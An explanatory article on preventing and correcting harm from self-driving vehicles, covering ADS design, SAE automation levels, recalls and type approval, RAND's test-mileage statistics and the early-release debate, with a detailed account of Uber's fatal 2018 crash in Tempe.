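# Preventing Harm Before Deployment and Correcting It Afterwards in Self-Driving Vehicles

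## Automated driving and the two approaches to harm

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck whose computers do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some weather. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers without a human driver. In 2020, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, became the first company to offer the public rides in driverless taxis. Rivals such as Zoox and Tesla have since put driverless cars on American streets.

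Self-driving vehicles can injure people, and developers and regulators have two broad ways of dealing with that. Pre-deployment prevention means finding dangerous behaviour and reducing it to an agreed level before the vehicle drives among the public. Incident-driven regulation means acting on crashes, near misses and traffic violations after they have exposed a fault. The choice matters more for robotaxis than for human drivers because the cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so hundreds or thousands of them can share a fault and be fixed by a single correction.

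### What an automated driving system does

The usual definition of an automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of transport engineers. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and reacting to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

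An ADS usually works in four successive stages. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to model the car's surroundings, including which space is free. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control carries out that plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a cyclist looks like, so developers show a neural network a great many examples and adjust it until it recognises new ones. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes wide use of such learned components to detect and track objects and predict their movement, and growing use in planning. Making the car follow a chosen path is a more settled engineering problem.

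A chain of separate modules helps safety work because engineers can check each module against its own specification and replace one without rechecking the whole system. Some newer designs instead use AI for the entire path from sensors to driving commands, which leaves no intermediate results to inspect. Even in modular designs, prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other, because what the robotaxi does affects whether a driver in the next lane will let it in. Engineers therefore learn less from checking the two modules one at a time.

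An automated car must also understand a scene, not just recognise the objects in it. Ullrich and colleagues compare a street outside a school with a highway where traffic has backed up in one lane. In both, the perception system detects free space ahead. The car can reasonably use that space on the highway, but outside the school, where lessons have just ended and a bus is waiting, children may run out between parked vehicles, and even the legal speed may be too fast. How the car should drive also depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday.

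### Who has to watch the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a typical human could). Most practical questions about responsibility concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some events on the road, so the driver must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system issues a request, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after that. At Level 4 nobody has to watch or take over. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the ADS must bring the car to a stable stop by itself, for example by parking on the shoulder. The standard calls this a minimal risk condition. Anyone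 inside is a passenger, including a person in the driver's seat. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4.

A Level 4 car may still get human help from a distance. For example, if it stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, a remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to go on. This is called remote assistance, and the ADS still does the driving. It differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time.

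People often misunderstand two things about the levels. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer Level 2 on some roads and Level 4 on others. A level also describes only how the designers have divided the work of driving between the person and the car, not how well either does it. A driver who ignores the road while using driver assistance still has the job of driving, and a Level 4 label is no evidence that the car drives safely.

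### The vocabulary of risk, on one street

Safety engineers use a handful of terms with fixed meanings. The example of a robotaxi on a residential road, with a 30 mph limit and parked cars along both sides, is enough to explain them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the ADS to drive, such as road types, areas, weather, speeds and times of day. Suppose this robotaxi's ODD covers the streets of one city, day and night, in dry weather and in rain, but not on ice. The residential road is inside the ODD on a wet evening but outside it after a freeze, when the ADS should not be driving there. Developers usually set the boundary based on technical limits, although they may also set it for business reasons.

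A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some circumstances. On this street, the hazard is passing the parked cars too fast to stop if somebody steps out between them, and it exists even when nobody does.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a rough example, a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. From 20 mph, the car stops in about 10 metres. From 30 mph, it is still moving at about 23 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. If a pedestrian steps out like this once in 100,000 passes, the event is a remote possibility for a single private car, but a fleet that uses the street 1,000 times a day will meet it about every hundred days.

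Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable by the standards of their society at the time. Few people, for example, would accept a fleet that hit a pedestrian on the same street every few months when driving more slowly would have prevented it. In automotive standards, "safe" means free of unreasonable risk, so a safe car can still hurt someone. Under American law, a defect concerns safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, according to *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a public guide from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

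So the developer makes the ADS slow to 20 mph beside parked cars. Someone can still step out 5 metres ahead, and on the same assumptions the car will hit them at about 19 mph. The risk that remains after all safety measures are in place is called residual risk. The developer has to decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it further or keep the robotaxi off such streets.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For this street, the claims might be that the ADS reliably detects parked cars, slows down beside them, and at the lower speed can stop for nearly everyone who steps out. Simulations, test-track trials with dummies and records from supervised driving would support those claims. A good reviewer would look for gaps. For example, the braking figure above holds for a dry road, but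 the ODD includes rain, so the argument is incomplete until somebody measures stopping distances on wet roads.

### Harm that nobody designed

Unintended harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, is harm that no one designed into the vehicle. It has three main sources.

One source of harm is a wrong or incomplete objective. Planning software has to weigh progress, comfort, traffic rules and distance from obstacles against one another. If the developers get the balance wrong or leave something out, the car can do what they specified and still be dangerous. Another source is a situation missing from training and testing, which can include only what people collected or imagined. A 2026 recall of Waymo's software may involve both. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because of "inappropriately prioritizing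 the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both. Avoiding hazards is a sensible objective, but in these cases the software could rank it above staying out of the construction zone.

The remaining source is people behaving in ways the designers did not expect. A Level 2 driver who has watched the car steer correctly for weeks may stop paying attention. SAE International describes user monitoring as a countermeasure to this over-reliance, useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 4 there is no driver to become complacent, but pedestrians, other motorists, police officers and remote assistants can still act unexpectedly.

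### From design to correction

The two approaches act at different points in the life of a vehicle, and they depend on different knowledge.

| Stage | What happens | Approach at work | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer sets the ODD and specifies how the ADS should behave | Prevention | What could go wrong on these roads, including events that have never happened |
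| Testing | The developer tries the ADS in simulation, on test tracks and on supervised drives | Prevention | How the ADS behaves in those situations, and how often they arise |
| Release | The company or an authority decides whether the residual risk is acceptable | Prevention | How much risk is acceptable, and whether the evidence is good enough |
| Public service | The company collects data on crashes, near misses and violations | Both | Whether incidents reach the people who can act on them |
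| Investigation | The company or regulator looks for the cause | Incident-driven | What happened, and whether it could happen again |
| Correction | The company changes the software, narrows the ODD or withdraws the cars | Incident-driven | Whether the change removes the cause |
| Follow-up | The company or regulator checks the result on the road | Incident-driven | Whether the behaviour has stopped |

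Prevention requires people to foresee harms that have not yet occurred. They may miss some, but when they succeed, no one has to be hurt first. Incident-driven regulation starts from a real event, which makes the problem much easier to define, but it depends on honest and prompt reporting. On January 23, 2026, for example, Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school earlier that day. Five days later, it filed the crash report that federal rules require. NHTSA (2026) then opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 of the company's driving systems.

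### Recalls and type approval

In the United States the main instrument of correction is the recall, a manufacturer's formal notice and remedy of a safety defect. A manufacturer must send NHTSA a defect report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the defect. The report describes the fault, the vehicles affected, the danger and the planned remedy. Owners of ordinary cars then receive a letter and have to arrange a repair, but NHTSA (2026) puts the average completion rate for vehicle recalls issued in 2024 at only 73.4%. A robotaxi operator that controls its own fleet can update the software itself. In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 driving systems because its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. Every Zoox vehicle on public roads had new software by December 19, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

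Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Of the 997 recalls of all kinds in 2025, NHTSA classed 123 as "influenced", meaning that the manufacturer acted at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and can proceed to a longer engineering analysis. NHTSA can also open a recall query to investigate whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The agency aims to finish preliminary evaluations and recall queries within eight months and engineering analyses within 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. An update can reach every car in the fleet without fixing the defect. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's remedy for cars that passed stopped school buses, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

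Under type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell or use it. The authority examines the design and the evidence for it, and the manufacturer must then build each vehicle to match the approved type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. The United States instead relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the performance requirements in federal standards. The government can check that declaration, but sometimes does so only after the cars are in service. In 2026 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's certification of its driverless Cybercab after the company had deployed the car commercially in Austin, Texas.

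Real regimes mix the two approaches. American manufacturers must meet federal standards before selling a vehicle and remain subject to recalls afterwards. Approval systems also include oversight after approval. The UN proposal for worldwide ADS rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a safety case and several kinds of testing, then monitoring and reporting for as long as the vehicles are in use.

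## The argument for prevention and the limits of proof by test driving

The argument for prevention begins with the risk of death, which cannot be corrected afterwards. A recall after a fatal crash protects other road users, but it does not help the person who died. If robotaxis could cause only minor damage, waiting for incidents would be a cheap and sensible way to learn about their faults, because developers could pay for the repairs.

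The argument for prevention also rests on consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to the risk. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out human drivers too, since nobody asked the cyclist about them either. But public authorities do require human drivers to pass a test before driving alone. Consent therefore supports the narrower demand that somebody answerable to the public, and not the company alone, should decide what risk the cyclist has to accept.

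Shared software also multiplies the harm from a single fault. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, and a fault injures one person every 10 million miles. The first injury comes after about three weeks on average. If the fault stays in place for the eight months that NHTSA allows for a preliminary evaluation, the fleet injures about eleven people.

Shared software also has an advantage. *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Huddleston and Skorup, 2019) points out that a shared map would show a hard-to-see crosswalk to every car using it, while each new human driver has to learn about the crosswalk individually. But a shared correction helps only after somebody has noticed the fault, and when regulation is driven by incidents, that often happens only after someone has been injured.

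### Whether lawsuits could do the job

The remaining premise is that the threat of being sued will not make companies careful enough. In principle it could, even without a regulator, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984) identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether a lawsuit is likely, and what each system costs to run.

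Liability fails most clearly when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up has $50 million in assets and its software has a fault with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so a $2 million fix is worth making. But the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000, and it saves money by leaving the fault alone. This problem is smaller for a subsidiary of a company as rich as Alphabet, so the premise applies more strongly to small developers than to large ones.

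The likelihood of a lawsuit is less clear-cut. After a crash with a driverless car, the victim usually knows whom to sue but needs the company's logs and software to prove what went wrong. People also rarely sue over a near miss, even when the same fault could have killed them. On running costs, courts spend nothing on a company until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to examine every developer. But few companies develop automated driving systems, and one examination can cover thousands of identical cars.

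The developer understands its own software better than any authority does, which favours liability because a badly informed regulator may demand the wrong precautions. Shavell identified this as the weak point of regulation in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which found neither liability nor regulation sufficient by itself and generally favoured using them together. His analysis supports some regulation before release but gives no reason to abolish lawsuits, and the regulator must still find out how safe the vehicle is.

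### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to test the safety of self-driving cars is to drive them in real traffic, with trained people ready to take over, and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, calculated how far the cars would have to drive, using human drivers as the benchmark. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven.

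The simplest case is a test fleet that never kills anyone. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, which for a very small F is almost exactly e to the power −Fn. The tester wants a clean run so long that a car no safer than the benchmark would manage it at most 5% of the time. Setting e to the power −Fn equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

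n = −ln 0.05 ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance required for 95% confidence, provided no one died. A single death would raise the required total to about 435 million miles.

The formula also shows that a short record without a fatal crash is weak evidence of safety. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. Drivers with the average human death rate would cover that distance without a death almost 99% of the time.

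The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two low rates apart. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet about 500 years. The same chance of detecting a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

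| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

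Crashes and injuries are much easier to measure than deaths because they happen more often, so developers can learn something about a fleet's ordinary collisions by test driving it before release. Estimating deaths from those collisions is harder. Among human drivers, minor and fatal crashes occur in a fairly stable ratio, but an automated system makes different mistakes. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper might still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

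*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a technical paper from SAE International, objected that RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles, like estimates by the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo, relied on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. It also has little effect on the 5 billion estimate, because a fleet with the assumed death rate would have about 43 fatalities over that distance, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well.

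Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards* (2017), estimated that 20,000 cars driving 12,000 miles each, or 240 million miles, could reveal a difference in death rates of more than 55%. That looks too optimistic, because even if those cars killed nobody, they would fall short of the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

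Other complications mostly make safety harder to prove by test driving. The human benchmark fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also covers motorcycles, old cars, drunk drivers and bad weather. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls it unfair to compare that whole population with a new robotaxi, full of safety equipment, driving slowly on good roads. A fairer benchmark would have a lower death rate, which would take more miles to confirm.

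The software also changes, so miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's. A developer with 100 test cars running around the clock and a new release every month would collect about 1.8 million miles on each version. An engineer can argue that the old miles still count because most of the software stayed the same, but that argument depends on an analysis of the change as well as on the mileage.

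Road data is still useful, but the mileage that could prove a low death rate accumulates only when many people are already exposed to the risk. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, testimony to a US House committee, Kalra (2017) said that safety could probably be demonstrated readily once the cars were in wide use. Waymo says its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, but most of that driving came after the public had begun to ride in them.

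### The case for releasing early

If nobody can prove safety before release, a regulator might keep the cars off the road until the evidence is overwhelming. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known argument against doing so. It compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

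The model behind it is simple. For each future year, it estimates road deaths with and without automated cars, and the difference is the number of lives saved or lost. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the assumptions: how much people drive, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, how fast automated cars spread, how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded.

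The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Over 15 years, releasing at 10% saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them. Over 30 years it did at least as well in every one, and in many cases the difference was more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
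| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very few of the 1.1 million lives would be saved in the first years, when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Based on 2013 figures, automated cars that drove 5% of all miles and were 10% safer would save about 160 lives a year. If they drove 80% of all miles and were 90% safer, they would save more than 23,000. The case for early release therefore depends on the cars improving a great deal and large numbers of people adopting them, both sooner than would have happened otherwise.

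Other advocates reach similar conclusions with different models. Huddleston and Skorup cite an estimate by their colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours light regulation of new technology. The colleagues estimated that a 10% delay in deployment would lead to about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years, and used the figure to argue against any requirement for approval before sale. Like RAND in its scenarios, they assumed that the cars on the road would be safer than the drivers they replaced.

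### Replies to the early-release argument

The main dispute is whether deployment causes the improvement. RAND's researchers acknowledged that waiting could do about as well as early release if the cars improved quickly without widespread use. They thought such rapid improvement implausible because machine learning depends on experience of many roads and conditions, which small test fleets gather slowly.

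But a system can gain experience without controlling the car. In her testimony, Kalra described shadow mode, in which the software makes driving decisions that the car does not carry out, and engineers compare them with what the human driver did. A large fleet of ordinary cars could supply experience this way within weeks or months. Kalra added that nobody had yet validated the method as a test of safety, that it may be expensive, and that it is no use to a developer without such a fleet. Shadow mode also cannot show how other people would have reacted to the software's choices, because the car never carries them out. Still, shadow mode and supervised driving weaken the assumption that members of the public must share the road with driverless cars before the cars can improve.

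The two RAND studies are also in tension. Releasing cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers requires someone to establish that they are. By the 2016 formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in the death rate. Kalra acknowledged the gap, asking how anyone would know that the cars had reached a particular level of safety before they were widely used. The 2017 model compares safety thresholds for release, and any threshold requires some check beforehand. The model is an argument against demanding near-perfection, so a regulator can accept it fully and still want good evidence that a car is at least slightly safer than a human driver.

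Another reply is that automated cars could reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 66 occupants and 24 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, which meets RAND's lower threshold, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 20%. Pedestrians would bear this added risk without having agreed to it, while the benefit would go mostly to people who chose to be in a car. Careful drivers could also be worse off, since a car slightly safer than the average driver may be less safe than a sober, experienced driver.

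Fraade-Blanar and Kalra suggest giving extra weight to crashes that involve pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This is a reasonable answer to the moral problem, but it makes the statistical problem worse. Each group has fewer deaths than the whole population, so showing that a car is safe for each group takes even more miles.

RAND's own researchers raised the danger of a backlash. A crash caused by even a relatively safe automated car, Kalra said in RAND's account of the work, could "grind the industry to a halt" and so lead to the greatest loss of life of all. If that is right, counting lives over decades can favour caution at the start, because a developer that releases too early puts the later gains at risk for everyone. It is hard to say how likely this is, and a backlash could also follow a crash that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The 2017 report ended up recommending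 something between the two extremes. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), it concluded that release at just above average human performance may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. (RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the research.)

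Regulators still cannot assume that inaction is safe. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has written about the risk of inaction, and in a 2015 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society he asked how to balance caution and urgency in bringing automated cars to market. Speeding, drunkenness, fatigue and other bad decisions by human drivers contribute to the great majority of crashes, so a rule that keeps a good automated car off the road also has victims, though nobody can identify them. Inaction can also mean letting companies set the level of risk themselves.

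Smith suggested that an automated car can often avoid part of the dilemma by driving carefully enough that a dangerous choice never arises, or by stopping quickly if one does. He also thought that emergency braking and steering systems might prevent some crashes in the near term. Framing the choice as early release or more deaths leaves out such options. *Selling AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the industry's talk of safety has largely silenced discussion of other ways to reduce road deaths.

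### Evidence that does not depend on miles

The RAND results rule out directly measuring, before release, that the death rate is low. A developer can still look for particular hazards and test the car against them, which requires far fewer trials by the same formula. Suppose a dummy steps out 12 metres ahead of the robotaxi on the residential street. The developer could complete about 300 runs of this test on a track in days, and if the car stops in time on every run, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 such events.

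A test result holds only for the situation tested. It doesn't show how the car would handle a child on a scooter or a wet road if the test included neither, and it cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with simulation, scenario tests, mathematical analysis and pilot studies, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with all of them. Existing standards only partly fill this gap. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra imagined an automated car that meets every federal vehicle standard and still drives into the nearest wall. This is possible because the standards cover such things as brakes, mirrors and fuel systems, and leave the driving to a human.

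Somebody therefore has to join different kinds of incomplete evidence into an argument, and most of that evidence belongs to the company, which chooses the scenarios, builds the simulator and keeps the logs. Shavell counted this problem of unequal knowledge against regulation, but Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025) treats it as a reason to regulate before vehicles go on sale. When a regulator knows less than the companies it oversees and depends on them for expertise, they can come to steer its decisions, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Stamp argues that capture does most damage after a crash, when the regulator has to confront a powerful company over facts that the company controls. Rules that set out everyone's duties before sale leave less to dispute, and a company that needs approval to earn any revenue has a strong reason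 to hand over its evidence.

Her main example is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. For each authorised vehicle, a company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or misleading them, is a crime. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Shavell's point and Stamp's can both be right, because the regulator's ignorance is a reason to leave the car's design to the designer and to make the designer disclose what it knows.

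Stamp's argument rests on the text of a new law and on studies of regulatory capture in other industries, so it cannot yet show that the Act prevents injuries. Companies can also influence rules while legislators are drafting them. During the UK consultation, Waymo said each developer should be able to choose and document its own methods, and the safety firm Edge Case Research wanted regulators to require a coherent account of safety without dictating its content. The law commissions that drew up the proposals decided the regulator should set the required level of safety. They also wanted specialist independent investigators for serious incidents, but Parliament created inspectors whose terms a government minister decides.

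An authority that reviews a developer's evidence before release also needs staff who can find what is missing from it. They must ask which situations the developer never tested, whether the simulator behaves like a real street, and who in the company can stop the cars from driving if the testing or simulator proves inadequate.

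## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a test programme without a safety plan

Nobody in Arizona reviewed Uber's safety evidence before the company tested self-driving cars there. Neither the state nor the federal government required an application from developers whose cars carried a human operator. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle driven by an automated driving system (ADS).

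Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS. Uber meant the system to reach roughly Level 4 on mapped routes, but during testing an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. That night the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

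### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, under street lights, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her from about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
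| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
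| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; the ADS registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The ADS sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions, or tracking history, and, for most classes of object, from a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. It then usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle there normally would. Neither prediction had her entering the car's lane, although she was walking towards it.

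At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane but still treated her as stationary. It planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was impossible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed.

Uber had designed the ADS to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, so that the software could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The ADS did not alert Vasquez when that second began. When it ended, the ADS still could not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not just reduce its severity.

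The lost second probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, braking 1.2 seconds before the crash would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

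The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

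### How one operator became the only safeguard

In an ordinary hazard review, a company identifies what could go wrong on a planned route and what would protect people if it did. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations was responsible for assessing those risks but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment among the factors that contributed to the crash.

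A review would almost certainly have raised the risk of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of doing so, although it might have predicted Elaine Herzberg's crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Yet Uber prepared its operators for jaywalkers by training them with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

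Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between competing commands. A reviewer who learns that engineers have disabled a safety system will normally ask whether its replacement does as much. Uber's system did less than Volvo's, which would brake to soften a collision. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. None of this broke a federal standard, so self-certification would not have caught it.

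Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

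Uber suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. A reviewer could have found this weakness by asking what the car would do if the operator did nothing.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, the second person recorded the software's mistakes. Uber then moved that task to a tablet beside the driver's seat, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that Uber's change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard.

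Operator inattention was the clearest case of a known hazard, and Uber's checks for it were weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber looked at video from inside its cars and identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had completed the route 73 times with the automated driving system in control. Decades of research had shown that people become worse at monitoring a machine as it becomes more reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB found that Uber had neither adequately recognised this risk nor developed effective measures against it.

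### What Uber and the regulators did next

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When the company resumed in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, accounted for jaywalking and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The technical conflict that had led Uber to disable Volvo's system took about nine months to resolve. Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so Volvo's system could stay on.

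In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber corrected the known fault, but not that it had found others. Uber's safety management system, meaning its standing rules, roles and reviews for controlling risk, was expected to need another four to five years to complete. When the NTSB reported, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, so there is little evidence about whether the corrections would have worked on a road like Mill Avenue.

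To have other developers checked without waiting for a crash, the NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing an ADS on public roads, and judge whether each plan contained appropriate safeguards. NHTSA already invited self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. An NTSB investigator said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

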